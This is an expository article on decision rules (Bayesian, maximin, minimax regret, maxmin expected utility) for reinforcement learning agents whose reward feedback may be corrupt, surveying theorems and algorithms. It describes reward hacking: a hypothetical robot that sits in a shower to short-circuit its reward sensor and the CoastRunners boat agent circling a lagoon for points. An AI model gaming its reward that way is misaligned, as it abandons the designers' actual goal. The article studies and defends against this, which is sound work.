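# Bayes, minimax regret or maxmin expected utility: decision rules for agents whose feedback may be corrupt

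## Corrupt feedback and the decision rules in dispute

In reinforcement learning, a software agent tries out actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect higher rewards. Its designers intend the reward to measure how well the agent is doing what they want. A faulty sensor, a software bug or a careless human rater can make some of the rewards wrong, and the agent cannot tell which ones. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, has several rules for an agent in this position. It can assign probabilities to the possibilities and maximise the average payoff (the Bayesian rule). It can keep the largest possible regret small (minimax regret). Or it can hold several probability distributions at once and maximise the lowest average payoff among them (maxmin expected utility). Statisticians and economists devised these rules for other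 purposes, and the rules can lead to different actions on the same evidence.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, causing it to give the maximum reading. A robot that relies on this reading will stay in the shower and stop cleaning.

That robot is hypothetical, but something very similar has happened in a video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat race in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course, not by making progress round it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each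 time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

The score in that race is the observed reward, the feedback the agent receives. Finishing the race stands for the true reward, which the designers want the agent to achieve but the agent does not observe directly. Feedback is corrupt when it differs systematically from the true reward, so collecting and averaging more of it does not remove the error.

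### A model of corrupt reward

The usual mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states the agent can be in, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of reaching each state after each action, and a reward for each state. Everitt and colleagues add one more ingredient, a corruption function C, and call the result a corrupt reward Markov decision process. The corruption function takes a state and the true reward there, and returns what the agent sees:

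observed reward in s = C(s, true reward in s)

All rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the shower, C returns 1 whatever the true reward is. In the kitchen, where the sensor works, C returns the true reward. In the boat race, the observed and true rewards agree on most of the course, but in the lagoon the observed reward is high and the true reward is 0. The model does not specify the source of the error, so it also covers an agent that hijacks its own reward channel and one that learns from a supervisor's behaviour but consistently misreads it.

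The agent does not know the transition function, the true reward function or the corruption function. It knows only a class of possibilities that includes the actual combination of the three. A "state of the world" here means one full hypothesis about all three functions, so it covers much more than a state the agent can be in, such as "in the shower".

The agent's only evidence is its history of states visited, actions taken and rewards observed, which does not include the true rewards. Suppose that in one possible world the shower is the best place for the robot to be and the sensor works, while in another the shower is worthless and the sensor is broken. In both, the sensor reads 1 in the shower. If the two worlds also agree on everything else the robot can observe, any given policy produces the same histories in both, so spending more time in the shower will not help the robot tell them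 apart. If the class contains every possible corruption function, this problem is no longer limited to particular cases, and Everitt and colleagues prove that no policy can then guarantee much.

They measure performance by regret. In a given state of the world, a policy's regret is the true reward that the best policy for that state would be expected to collect over some period, minus what the policy itself would be expected to collect. The best policy is the one an agent would follow if it knew the true state. Because regret counts true reward, the boat agent has high regret despite its record score. A policy's worst-case regret is its largest regret over the whole class. This measure is not quite neutral, because minimax regret is designed to minimise it, and that matters when a Bayesian agent does badly on it.

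### How corruption differs from noise

Most reinforcement learning methods already allow for unreliable rewards, but corruption is a separate problem because its errors need not average out. In the standard noisy model, which *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) takes as its starting point, each reward is a random draw whose mean equals the true expected reward, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. If single ratings scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of 100 independent ratings has a standard error of 0.03, and the average of 10,000 has one of 0.003. The shower sensor's 10,000 readings are all exactly 1, so if the true reward is 0, their average is wrong by 1, just as each reading is.

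Biased feedback can still be useful, though, if the bias can be estimated. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) deals with agents that operate a computer while a second model looks at the screen and judges whether they have completed the task. The judge makes mistakes in both directions. The paper builds on a result by Wang and colleagues, who showed how to construct an unbiased estimate of the true reward given an estimate of the process that corrupts the rewards. For example, if a yes-or-no judge passes 10% of failed attempts and rejects 20% of successful ones, and a share x of attempts succeed, the share it passes is 0.8x + 0.1(1 − x), or 0.1 + 0.7x. An observed pass rate of 45% therefore means a true success rate of 50%. This correction requires the two error rates. Without them, a 45% pass rate could also come from a flawless judge and a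 true success rate of 45%.

Random corruption is easier to handle than corruption concentrated in one place. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning* lets an adversary replace a fraction of the rewards with arbitrary values, but that fraction is below one half, and an independent random draw determines whether the adversary can act each time. For any given state and action, the agent can therefore expect most of its readings over time to be sound, so a robust average can limit the effect of the corrupt ones. In the shower, every reading is corrupt, so a robust average doesn't help.

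Econometricians have long made the same distinction. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, separates statistical imprecision, which vanishes as the sample grows, from identification problems, which persist at any sample size and which only better data can ease. Econometricians speak of partial identification when an unlimited sample would rule out some logically possible answers but still leave several.

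Missing data are Manski's standard example. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1, a fifth of them are missing for unknown reasons, and the rest average 0.6. The overall average could be as low as 0.48, if every missing rating was 0, or as high as 0.68, if every one was 1. Doubling the sample doubles the number of missing ratings, so the interval stays just as wide. An agent that knew which fifth of its feedback was worthless would face the same interval, but if it knew only that some fifth was worthless, the interval could be up to twice as wide.

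So the agent may learn all it can from its feedback and still not know which of several states of the world it is in, when the best action differs between them. It then needs a rule for choosing an action.

### The rules and their formulas

V(a, w) is the true reward that option a brings in state of the world w, where an option can be a single action or a whole policy. As Manski notes, all sides agree that an option should be rejected if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. They disagree about how to choose among the remaining options.

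Bayesian expected value calls for a prior, a probability p(w) for every state of the world, and the agent chooses the option with the highest average:

max over a of Σ p(w) · V(a, w)

Manski traces the recommendation to the 1700s. The statistician Leonard Savage gave it its modern form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), where he derived it from axioms about consistent preference.

Maximin does without probabilities. The agent looks up the worst outcome of each option and takes the option for which that worst outcome is best:

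max over a of [ min over w of V(a, w) ]

The rule goes back to Abraham Wald, who between 1939 and 1950 recast statistics as a theory of action. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) describes how Wald came to see a statistical problem as a game against Nature. He thought it "not unreasonable", when Nature's choice is unknown, to behave as if Nature wanted to make the expected loss as large as possible, though he did not think Nature was hostile.

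Minimax regret came out of a book review. In 1951 Savage reviewed Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* and complained that Wald had not distinguished two meanings of loss. Loss can mean a low payoff, or it can mean the shortfall from the best payoff available in that state of the world. Savage called the first version ultra-pessimistic and said that nobody had ever seriously justified it. The second is regret:

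regret(a, w) = [ max over b of V(b, w) ] − V(a, w)

and the rule is to make the largest regret as small as possible:

min over a of [ max over w of regret(a, w) ]

Two of the competing rules therefore trace back to Savage, though he came to favor one over the other. Giocoli reports that by 1961 he was calling the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure".

The remaining rules suit an agent that has some idea of the probabilities but cannot settle on exact ones. It holds a set of priors, Γ, containing every distribution that the evidence leaves open. Maxmin expected utility then judges each option by its lowest expected value over the set:

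max over a of [ min over p in Γ of Σ p(w) · V(a, w) ]

Gilboa and Schmeidler axiomatized maxmin expected utility in 1989. Statisticians had arrived at the rule separately, and James Berger's 1985 textbook treats it under the name Gamma-minimax. Statisticians minimize the maximum expected loss, which is equivalent to maximizing the minimum expected utility when loss is defined as negative utility. *Γ-Minimax*, a tutorial chapter, places the rule between the Bayesian and minimax approaches.

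Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, gives an example of how using a set of priors can change a choice. A gambler knows only that a coin lands heads with probability between 28% and 70%, and must choose among six bets. Within that range, expected value favours a bet on tails if the probability of heads is below 2/5, a bet that pays something either way if it is between 2/5 and 2/3, and a bet on heads if it is above 2/3. Under maxmin expected utility, the gambler takes a different bet, which pays 2.35 however the coin lands but is not the best of the six at any single probability in the range.

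One can also apply regret to a set of priors. The agent then chooses the option whose largest expected regret over the set is smallest, which is Gamma-minimax regret:

min over a of [ max over p in Γ of Σ p(w) · regret(a, w) ]

Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, put all five rules in one notation, which shows how they are related. If Γ contains a single prior, maxmin expected utility and Gamma-minimax regret both reduce to Bayesian expected value. If Γ contains every possible prior, maxmin expected utility becomes maximin and Gamma-minimax regret becomes minimax regret. Choosing a rule therefore means deciding how many priors to admit and, separately, whether to measure an option by what it earns or by how far it falls short of the best.

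### One choice under five rules

An agent receives feedback that recommends a course of action, and the feedback is either intact or corrupt. The agent has three options. It can follow the recommendation, which brings a true reward of 1.0 if the feedback is intact and 0 if it is corrupt. It can check first, for example by asking a person, which brings 0.7 if the feedback is intact and 0.4 if it is corrupt. Or it can ignore the feedback and take a safe default, which brings 0.45 either way.

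| Option | True reward if intact | True reward if corrupt | Regret if intact | Regret if corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Check first | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Fall back | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 |

Each regret is the best payoff in the column minus the option's payoff. The best payoff is 1.0 if the feedback is intact and 0.45 if it is corrupt. No option does at least as well as another in both payoff columns, so dominance rules out none of them.

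Under maximin, the agent chooses the action with the highest worst-case payoff. The worst payoffs are 0 for acting on the feedback, 0.4 for checking it first and 0.45 for falling back on the default, so the agent falls back. Under minimax regret, it chooses the action with the smallest maximum regret. The largest regrets are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.55, in the same order, so the agent checks first. The default has the largest regret because it gives up 0.55 when the feedback is good.

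A Bayesian agent needs a prior probability of corruption, p. On average, following the signal is worth 1 − p, checking is worth 0.7 − 0.3p, and the default is worth 0.45. Following is best when p is below 3/7 (about 43%), checking is best between 3/7 and 5/6, and the default is best above 5/6. The Bayesian rule can therefore recommend any of the three options, depending on the agent's prior.

These thresholds also show which priors would lead a Bayesian to act as the prior-free rules do. The agent that falls back under maximin acts like a Bayesian who is at least five-sixths sure that the feedback is corrupt. Minimax regret matches a Bayesian's choice once the agent may randomise. If the agent follows the signal with probability 5/14 and checks otherwise, its expected regret is about 0.19 in both states, compared with a maximum of 0.30 if it always checks. A Bayesian is willing to mix those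 two options only at p = 3/7, where they are equally good. This is the least favourable prior for regret, meaning the prior that maximises the expected regret of the best response. Lim and Park show more generally that where the game against Nature has an equilibrium, the minimax rule is a Bayes rule for the least favourable prior.

The rules can disagree in this way even without carefully chosen payoffs. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2019) gives an example in which an investor chooses among stocks under three economic scenarios. Maximin, minimax regret and a plain average over the scenarios each rank a different stock first.

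Now suppose the agent knows only that the probability of corruption is somewhere from 0.1 to 0.5. If we again consider only the unmixed options, the two rules for sets of priors give these figures.

| Option | Lowest expected value | Largest expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | 0.50 | 0.225 |
| Check first | 0.55 | 0.275 |
| Fall back | 0.45 | 0.495 |

Maxmin expected utility and Gamma-minimax regret are both worst-case rules, but they lead to different choices here, with the same payoffs and the same set of priors. The agent checks first under maxmin expected utility and follows the signal under Gamma-minimax regret.

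This happens because the two rules have their worst cases at different probabilities. A higher chance of corruption never raises the expected value of any of the three options, so under maxmin expected utility the worst case for all of them is p = 0.5, where following earns 0.50 and checking earns 0.55. For expected regret, the worst case for following is still p = 0.5, but for checking it is p = 0.1, where the feedback is very probably fine and the check mostly wastes reward.

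Lim and Park attribute the difference to what they call the oracle term, the expected reward of someone who knows the true state of the world and picks the best option for it. That term depends on the prior. At p = 0.5 the oracle earns 0.725 on average, so the agent that follows the signal and earns 0.50 falls short by 0.225. At p = 0.1 the oracle earns 0.945, so the agent that checks and earns 0.67 falls short by 0.275. Following does poorly at p = 0.5 partly because corrupt feedback leaves little for anyone to earn. Regret, unlike expected value, subtracts that effect. With a single prior, the oracle term is the same for every option, so both measures rank the options identically and a Bayesian never has to choose between them.

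In this example, the lower end of the interval makes no difference under maxmin expected utility. The agent behaves like a Bayesian who puts the chance of corruption at 0.5, whether the lower end is 0.1 or 0.4. But the lower end matters a good deal under Gamma-minimax regret. If the agent learned that corruption was at least 35% likely, the largest expected regret of checking would drop to about 0.21, below the 0.225 of following, and the agent would switch from following to checking. Evidence that the feedback is probably sound can therefore justify trusting it under Gamma-minimax regret without changing the agent's choice under maxmin expected utility.

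## What must be assumed about the corruption

An agent that treats every corruption function as possible can learn nothing about the true reward from its readings. Everitt and colleagues prove this by pairing each state of the world with another that has the same readings but reversed true rewards.

### Mirror worlds

Take any state of the world and turn its true rewards upside down, so that a reward of r becomes 1 − r and the best places become the worst. Then change the corruption function to compensate, so that it does to 1 − r whatever it used to do to r:

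mirror reward in s = 1 − true reward in s

mirror C(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x)

The agent's reading in the mirror world is C(s, 1 − (1 − r)) = C(s, r), the same as in the original world, and the transitions are also the same. Suppose the house robot's sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. These readings are right in one world and wrong in its mirror image, where the shower is worth nothing and cleaning the kitchen is worth 1 per step.

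If the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, a class that includes every reward function and every corruption function also includes the mirror image of each of its worlds. The proof of the theorem then takes four steps.

1. A policy picks actions from the history alone, and both worlds produce the same histories with the same probabilities. The agent therefore behaves identically in both. At each step the two true rewards add up to 1, so a policy that collects G on average over t steps in the original collects t − G in the mirror world.
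2. Let M be the most that any policy can collect on average in the original, and m the least. The policy that does worst in the original does best in the mirror world, where it collects t − m.
3. A policy's regret is M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G), or G − m, in the mirror world. These add up to M − m whatever G is, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more.
4. M − m is also the regret of the worst policy in the original world. Pick the world where this is largest, and it follows that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy there is.

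Over 100 steps, a robot that spends a share x of its time in the shower has a regret of 100(1 − x) if the sensor works and 100x if it is backwards. Tossing a coin gives a regret of 50 in either case, and no policy can do better in both cases.

With more than two places to choose from, the agent can lose more than half of the available reward. Suppose it can move freely among n places that all give the same reading, and that one of them is worth 1 and the rest 0. It can only be in one place at a time, so there is some place where it spends at most 1/n of its time. If that place is the one worth 1, the agent loses at least 1 − 1/n of the available reward.

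None of the decision rules avoids this problem. Maximin ranks all policies equally, because the class includes worlds in which every true reward is 0 and so every policy has the same worst outcome. In the robot's case, minimax regret does favour one policy, the coin toss, but that policy ignores the sensor.

A Bayesian agent updates its odds by comparing how probable the evidence is in each world. All evidence is equally probable in two mirror worlds, so the odds between them never change. If the prior gives each world the same probability as its mirror image, every policy has an expected value of t/2, so the agent has no reason to prefer one. If the prior favours worlds in which sensors work, the agent will act on its sensor's readings, but it trusted the sensor just as much before taking any. A set of priors doesn't help if it includes, for each prior, the one that swaps the probabilities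 of every world and its mirror image. A policy's expected values under those two priors add up to t, so its lowest expected value is at most t/2.

This is the extreme case of partial identification. In Manski's example of missing ratings, the average still had to lie between 0.48 and 0.68. Here, even if the agent has a reading from every state, each state's true reward could be anything from 0 to 1, because some corruption function would turn that reward into the reading the agent got.

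Hardly anyone thinks that a sensor is as likely to be exactly backwards as to work. The theorem is useful because it shows that an assumption about corruption must allow some worlds while ruling out their mirror images. The agent may still be left with several possible worlds, but this is a problem only if the best action differs among them.

### A limit on the number of corrupt states

The most direct assumption is that at most q states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues combine it with a set of safe states, such as the laboratory where the designers built the agent and checked its sensor. The limit on corrupt states excludes most mirror worlds, because the mirror image of a world with an accurate sensor has false readings in nearly every state.

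Suppose there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and the agent observes a reward of 0 in the first and 1 in the second. If at most one state is corrupt, the true rewards can't be 1 in the first and 0 in the second, because both observations would have to be false. The true rewards must then be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. The second state is at least as good as the first in all three cases and better in one, so the agent can go there without first choosing a decision rule.

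Usually, any state outside the safe set could be one of the q corrupt ones, so the assumption doesn't show whether a particular one is corrupt. If three states read 1, 0.9 and 0.2 and one may be corrupt, the first could be worth 0, and an agent that settled there would lose 0.9 per step. If instead the second were worth 0, an agent that settled there would lose 1 per step. Everitt and colleagues show that a Bayesian agent can suffer nearly the largest possible regret under this assumption, and that a quantiliser, which picks at random among high-scoring states, does better when corrupt states are rare. They also considered the assumption that no reading is off by more than a small amount, but the shower and boat race examples both violate it.

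### Corruption that stands out

Corrupt readings are easier to deal with if they stand out from nearby readings. In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) assume that the true rewards of two states never differ by more than the distance between the states, so similar states have similar true rewards. The designers supply the measure of distance. Two readings conflict if they differ by more than the distance between their states. The corruption is "spiky" if every corrupt state conflicts with the sound states more than any sound state conflicts with all the other states.

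The algorithm ranks the states by how much they conflict with others and works down the list, marking each one as corrupt until it reaches a state that doesn't conflict with any unmarked state. If the corruption is spiky, all the corrupt states rank above the sound ones, and each conflicts with sound states, so the algorithm marks them all. It then stops because the remaining states are sound, and their rewards are smooth, so they don't conflict with each other.

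Mancuso and colleagues tried this on a five-by-five grid. The true reward falls from 10 in the goal corner to 6 along the two far edges, and two other corners read 11 but are worth only 6. If distance is the number of moves between two cells and the true reward can change by at most 1 per move, each corrupt corner conflicts with eight sound cells, and sound cells conflict only with the corrupt corners. Smoothness also limits what a corrupt corner could really be worth, which could otherwise be anything. One neighbouring cell is worth 7, so the corner must be worth at least 6, and the other is worth 6, so the corner can be worth at most 7.

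During training, the agent replaces each corrupt reading with the lowest value that smoothness allows, which applies a worst-case rule one state at a time. An agent trained on the raw readings went straight to a corrupt corner and earned a true reward of 48 on average. The agent with the detector earned 64, the same as an agent that could see the true rewards, but took about 1.8 times as many episodes to get there. Mancuso and colleagues prove that the result is optimal by assuming that some optimal policy avoids every corrupt state. In a second grid, corrupt cells on the way to the goal violated that assumption, but the agent still learned the best policy.

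Two small grids are weak evidence, and the assumption is demanding. Mancuso and colleagues themselves describe smooth rewards with spiky corruption as "a particularly strong prior". Somebody has to supply the distance, and it has to be right about rewards that nobody observes. Even then, a wide patch of corruption whose readings rise gradually towards the middle would pass as sound, and a single state that really was far better than its neighbours would look corrupt.

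### A budget for corruption

Most of the theoretical work limits the total amount of corruption but not where it occurs. Much of it concerns bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses from a set of options, such as advertisements to display, and sees a noisy reward for the one it picks. The corruption budget C is an upper limit on the sum of the absolute errors over all T steps, excluding ordinary noise. Ten readings that are each off by 0.5 use up a budget of 5. Lykouris and colleagues introduced this model in 2018 with click fraud in mind. The results hold even if an adversary places the errors where they do most harm, so they also cover accidental errors.

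Without corruption, the regret of a good bandit algorithm grows roughly as √T, where T is the number of steps. Ignoring constants, that is about 100 after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million, so the average loss per step keeps shrinking. With a total corruption of C, the aim is a regret of about √T + C, so that each unit of corruption reduces the agent's reward by about one unit.

Corruption can move the average of n readings of an option by at most C/n, so an agent that knows C can widen its margin of error by that much before it gives up on the option. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm for problems in which d features describe each option. The algorithm gives less weight to readings of options it knows little about, because a single false reading would do the most damage there. Its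 regret is of order d√T + dC, which is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors.

*Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (Castiglioni and Stradi, 2026) uses a known budget differently. A seller sets a price for each buyer and learns only whether the buyer bought, and up to C of these answers are false. In the simplest version of the algorithm, the seller also learns when a price was close to the buyer's valuation, and keeps 2C + 1 separate collections of evidence. Each false answer enters at most one collection, so at least C + 1 collections contain none. The seller uses each collection to estimate a lower bound on what the buyer will pay, then charges the (C + 1)-th highest of these estimates. At most C estimates can be too high because of false answers, so false answers cannot push the price above what the buyer will pay.

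In practice, nobody is likely to know C. In *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021) therefore run several copies of an algorithm, each with a different guess at C, and choose one at random in each round. A copy with a low guess learns faster because it makes less allowance for corruption. If it does clearly worse than a copy with a higher guess, its guess was probably too low, and the method drops it. This was the first method for reinforcement learning with a limited number of states to achieve worst-case regret of about √T + C without knowing C.

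Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier proved a bound of about √T + C². Their algorithm never permanently discards a policy. It occasionally retries those that look poor, so a good policy whose early feedback was corrupted can recover. With T = 10,000 and C = 100, and ignoring constants, their bound is 10,100, which guarantees nothing if the agent can lose at most 1 per step. The bound of Wei and colleagues is 200.

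Later work extends such results to more settings. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) gives an algorithm for the basic bandit problem that doesn't require a value for C. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) gives a regret of about d√T + d^1.5·C for unknown C when the situations the agent faces depend on one another over time; previously this was known only for independent situations. Castiglioni and Stradi also have an algorithm for a seller who doesn't know C. It sometimes sets a price slightly above its estimate of what the buyer will pay, and a sale at that price shows that the estimate was too low. Not knowing C adds only a term in log² T to the regret, and they prove that some such term is unavoidable if the regret is to grow only in proportion to C.

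Other recent results still require an upper limit on the corruption in advance. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) covers human feedback in which an adversary has flipped some of the labels. Its regret bound has one term that grows with the square root of the number of episodes and another that grows with C, but the designers must supply a valid upper limit on the flips. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (2026) gives an algorithm that infers an objective from observed choices, with regret of at most 14dR + 6C however long it runs, where R sets the scale of the problem. The algorithm needs an upper limit on C to get that bound, but it can tolerate corruption up to the order of dR without one.

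### What an unknown budget can hide

The methods that work without knowing C all assume that the adversary fixes the corruption before seeing the agent's action. If the adversary can see the action first, the guarantee is impossible. He et al. (2022) proved this, and *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (Kim, Lee and Yun, 2026) gives a short version of the argument, similar to the mirror worlds.

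In this example, an agent chooses between two options at each of a million steps. In the first world, option A gives an average reward of 0.1, option B gives 0, and all the feedback is sound. Each try of B adds 0.1 to the agent's regret, so an agent whose regret here is at most 1,000 tries B at most 10,000 times on average. In the second world, A is unchanged and B really gives 0.2, but the adversary subtracts 0.2 from the reading each of the first 20,000 times the agent tries B. The two worlds look the same until the agent has tried B 20,000 times, and with probability at least one half it never does. Its expected regret in the second world is therefore at least 49,000. The total corruption C is at most 4,000, so a regret of √T + C would be at most 5,000.

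The agent's efficiency on sound feedback therefore makes it vulnerable. It gives up on B quickly, so an adversary needs only a few false readings to keep it away. According to He and colleagues, any algorithm that is nearly optimal on clean data can tolerate a total corruption of at most about √T. An algorithm that spends more steps exploring might tolerate more. If the designers know an upper limit on C, even a generous one, they avoid this problem, though Kim and colleagues note that a higher limit can mean a weaker bound. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) shows that an agent that knows the corruption budget can cope with an adversary who sees each action, even when the true rewards keep changing.

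Whether regret is calculated from the losses before or after corruption affects the bound. Di and Gu use the clean rewards, and by that measure regret proportional to C is unavoidable. Zhao and Tan (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits*, use the corrupted losses, as if these were what the agent really suffered. Their algorithm's regret stays of order √T whatever the losses are, and grows only with log T and √C when most of the feedback is sound, which appears much better than √T + C. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) has a similar √C term for reinforcement learning. Calculating regret from the corrupted losses makes sense if market prices shift or an opponent changes tactics, but if the sensor is broken, an agent can do very well by this measure and achieve nothing its designers wanted, as the boat agent did.

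### Why a budget does not help in the shower

Even the right kind of bound is no help if the agent keeps returning to the same corrupt state. Suppose the kitchen is worth 0.5 and its sensor is sound, while the shower reads 1 but is really worth 1 in one world and 0 in another. The robot runs for 10,000 steps with an algorithm whose regret on sound feedback is at most √T, or 100. In the first world it loses 0.5 for every step in the kitchen, so it can spend at most 200 steps there on average. It gets the same readings in the second world and behaves the same way, so it spends at least 9,800 steps in the shower on average. Its expected regret in the second world is therefore at least 4,900, out of a maximum of 5,000.

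This doesn't contradict the guarantee. Each step in the shower adds 1 to the total corruption, so C is at least 9,800 and √T + C is at least 9,900, nearly twice the largest loss possible. The bound therefore holds but rules out no possible loss. In fact, the robot stays in the shower because of the guarantee of low regret on sound feedback.

The problem is even worse for algorithms that don't need to know C, because their budgets generally count the largest error on any available option at each step, whether or not the agent chooses it. A permanently broken shower adds 1 to C at every step, even if the robot never goes in, so C equals T.

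Growth in C doesn't always prevent learning. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (Maity and Mitra, 2024) lets an adversary corrupt a fixed share ε of the steps, so C can grow in proportion to T. The paper shows that the adversary can then make the error of ordinary Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, arbitrarily large. If the true reward is 1 but one reading in a hundred is −300, the average is about −2. The paper's version of Q-learning limits the influence of extreme readings, but leaves an error of order √ε that more data won't remove. Like other robust averages, it also fails in the shower, so the robot needs information about the shower from another source.

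### Cross-checked feedback

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a robot whose reward sensor is broken in the shower can learn the reward for showering only while it is there. Everitt and colleagues consider decoupled feedback, which lets an agent learn about one state while it is in another. For instance, the robot might ask a person in the kitchen whether it should be showering. They assume that whether a report is corrupt depends on the state the agent is in when it receives the report, not on the state the report describes, and that reports are corrupt in at most q states.

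In the earlier example, the two states had readings of 0 and 1. Now the agent receives reports on both states in each state. In both, the reports are 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. The table shows which states would have to be corrupt for each possible pair of true rewards.

| True rewards | Corrupt, if each state reports only on itself | Corrupt, if both states report on both |
|---|---|---|
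| 0 and 1 | neither | neither |
| 0 and 0 | the second | both |
| 1 and 1 | the first | both |
| 1 and 0 | both | both |

If at most one place is corrupt, three possibilities remain in the middle column but only one remains in the last, so in that column the agent knows the true rewards.

The general theorem says that the agent can learn the whole true reward function in finite expected time if, for each state, it can receive reports either in a safe place or in more than 2q places. In a safe place, it believes the report. Otherwise it takes a majority vote, which works because at most q reports are false, so at least q + 1 are true, and the true ones all agree. The two places in the table were enough for q = 1 only because their reports matched. If they had disagreed, the agent would have known that one was corrupt but not which.

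A finite number of steps can still be very large. For an agent that wanders at random, the limit Everitt and colleagues prove is about 20 billion steps with ten states, four actions and journeys of up to five steps on average. A sensible explorer would be much quicker. If a Bayesian agent can learn the true rewards, its average regret per step also falls to zero in the long run, as long as its prior gives every possible world some probability.

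An agent that learns only from its own reward sensor meets the conditions only if there is no corruption, because it observes each state's reward only from that state. Careful human evaluations given to the agent in the laboratory can meet the conditions. Stories about how people behave can also meet them, and an agent could come across such stories in many places.

The weak point is the assumption that errors depend on where the agent hears a report. If people everywhere have the same mistaken idea about showers, asking more of them only enlarges the majority for the wrong answer. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that irrational behaviour and biased evaluations probably need different assumptions. Without a limit on corruption, the agent again can't tell a world with no corrupt places from one where all are corrupt in the same way.

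Watching what people do may not be enough either. In essence, Everitt and colleagues give an example in which a robot sharing two rooms with a person tries to work out which room the person prefers. In room 2 it always sees the person choose to stay, yet half the time they end up in room 1. Perhaps the person wants to stay and staying works only half the time. Or perhaps the person wants to leave, leaving works only half the time, and the robot misreads the action whenever it is in room 2. Both explanations predict the same observations. The person's actions in room 1 don't reveal a preference, because they don't affect where the person goes next. A robot that thinks misreading is the less likely explanation will stay in room 2 for good, and if it is wrong, its regret is as large as it can be.

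## The case for Bayesian expected value

Bayesians treat corrupt feedback as one more thing the agent is unsure about. The agent starts with a probability that its feedback is corrupt, revises it as readings come in, and chooses the option with the highest expected true reward. Everitt and colleagues contrast this agent with an ordinary reinforcement learner, which may hold the same beliefs but maximises expected observed reward. If each agent is sure that its reward sensor will read 1 in the shower, the ordinary learner goes there, while the Bayesian agent does so only if it also thinks the reading is likely enough to be right.

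### When a result looks too good

Suppose the agent starts with a 0.1 probability that its feedback is corrupt. Corrupt feedback always gives the maximal reward, while intact feedback gives it on only 5% of tasks, because perfect results are rare. The agent then receives a maximal reward. By Bayes' theorem:

P(corrupt | maximal reward) = (0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.1 / 0.145 ≈ 0.69

Out of 1,000 agents in this position, 100 would have corrupt feedback, and all of them would see a maximal reward. Only 45 of the other 900 would. A maximal reward is therefore more likely to come from corrupt feedback than from perfect work.

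In the earlier example with three options, the agent switches from following its feedback to checking it when the probability of corruption reaches 3/7, and to the safe default when it reaches 5/6. After one perfect score the probability is 0.69, so the agent checks. If a second, unrelated task also brings a perfect score, the probability rises to 0.98 and the agent takes the safe default. But if the agent repeats the first task, and an intact sensor would also have repeated its reading, the second score is not evidence of corruption or of its absence, and the probability stays at 0.69.

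The agent distrusts a perfect score only if intact feedback rarely gives one. If intact feedback gave perfect scores on more than about 15% of tasks, the probability of corruption after one perfect score would stay below 3/7, and the agent would keep following the feedback.

### Savage's axioms and the sure-thing principle

Why should an agent have probabilities at all, and why should it take averages? Savage's answer starts from preferences between acts, where an act is a function that gives an outcome for every state of the world. He proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, there is a probability p and a utility u such that the agent ranks every act a by

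Σ p(w) · u(a(w))

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) explain in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that the probability p represents the agent's beliefs and the utility u represents its taste for outcomes. Beliefs and tastes can be separated only if the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the state of the world in which it occurs. Savage's theorem also requires some technical conditions, such as continuity. It derives the agent's probabilities from the agent's preferences instead of assuming them.

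The best-known axiom is the sure-thing principle. Savage introduced it with the example of a businessman considering buying a property just before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat was going to win, and also if he knew the Republican was, so he should buy without knowing who will win. Similarly, if an agent would rather check its feedback than follow it both when the sensor is old and when it is new, it should check without finding out the sensor's age.

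Expected value satisfies this principle because the average over all states is a weighted average of the averages in the two cases:

EV(a) = P(E) · EV(a given E) + P(not E) · EV(a given not E)

If checking has the higher value in both cases, it has the higher value overall. Maxmin expected utility can violate this principle, because the worst prior for one option may not be the worst for another.

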